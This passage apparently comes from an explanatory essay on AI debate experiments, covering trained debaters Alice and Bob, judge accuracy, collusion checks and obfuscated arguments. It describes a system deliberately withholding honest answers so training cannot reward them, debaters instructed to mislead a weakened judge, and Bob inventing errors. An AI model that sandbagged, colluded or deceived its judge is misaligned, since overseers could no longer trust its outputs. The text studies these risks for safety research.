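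Training can only reinforce what a system tries, and Michael and colleagues saw that this applies to dishonest debaters too. Their judges' 84% accuracy might reflect debaters who never found the best dishonest strategy, and finding out would take systems under much stronger pressure to win. A system might also avoid trying honest answers, so that training never rewards them. Kenton and colleagues tested a mild form of this by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, apparently in about a fifth of the steps. Early on, Alice did give wrong answers, though she sometimes wrote that she was supposed to be wrong. A system that deliberately hid its ability might leave training much less to reward.

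The zero-sum reward should prevent the players from cooperating, but this was worth checking in the DeepMind experiment because the same network played both sides. The researchers instructed both players to mislead the weakened judge, with Bob defending Alice when she was wrong and attacking her when she was right. Her peak accuracy was about the same as without these instructions, although Bob kept inventing errors and the judge's verdicts were worse. In early tests that allowed a draw, debate did no better than training without Bob. The reward also overrode Bob's usual prompt, which told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so at first but rarely conceded anything later in training.

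Obfuscated arguments hardly arise in these tests. A solution to a competition problem is short enough for the judge to read in full, so Alice can't spread one error over thousands of steps. The judge also decides whether her final answer is right instead of checking a single step. Kenton and colleagues point out that this can be harder, because a judge who finds a flaw in the reasoning may still have to work out the answer alone.

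One of their prompts covers the case where Bob can't find an error. It tells him to name the part that most deserves the judge's attention rather than call the solution correct, since he may have missed the mistake. Bob quibbled just as he did under the usual prompt. With a long argument, the judge would then be no better able than in 2020 to tell whether Bob's suspicion was justified.
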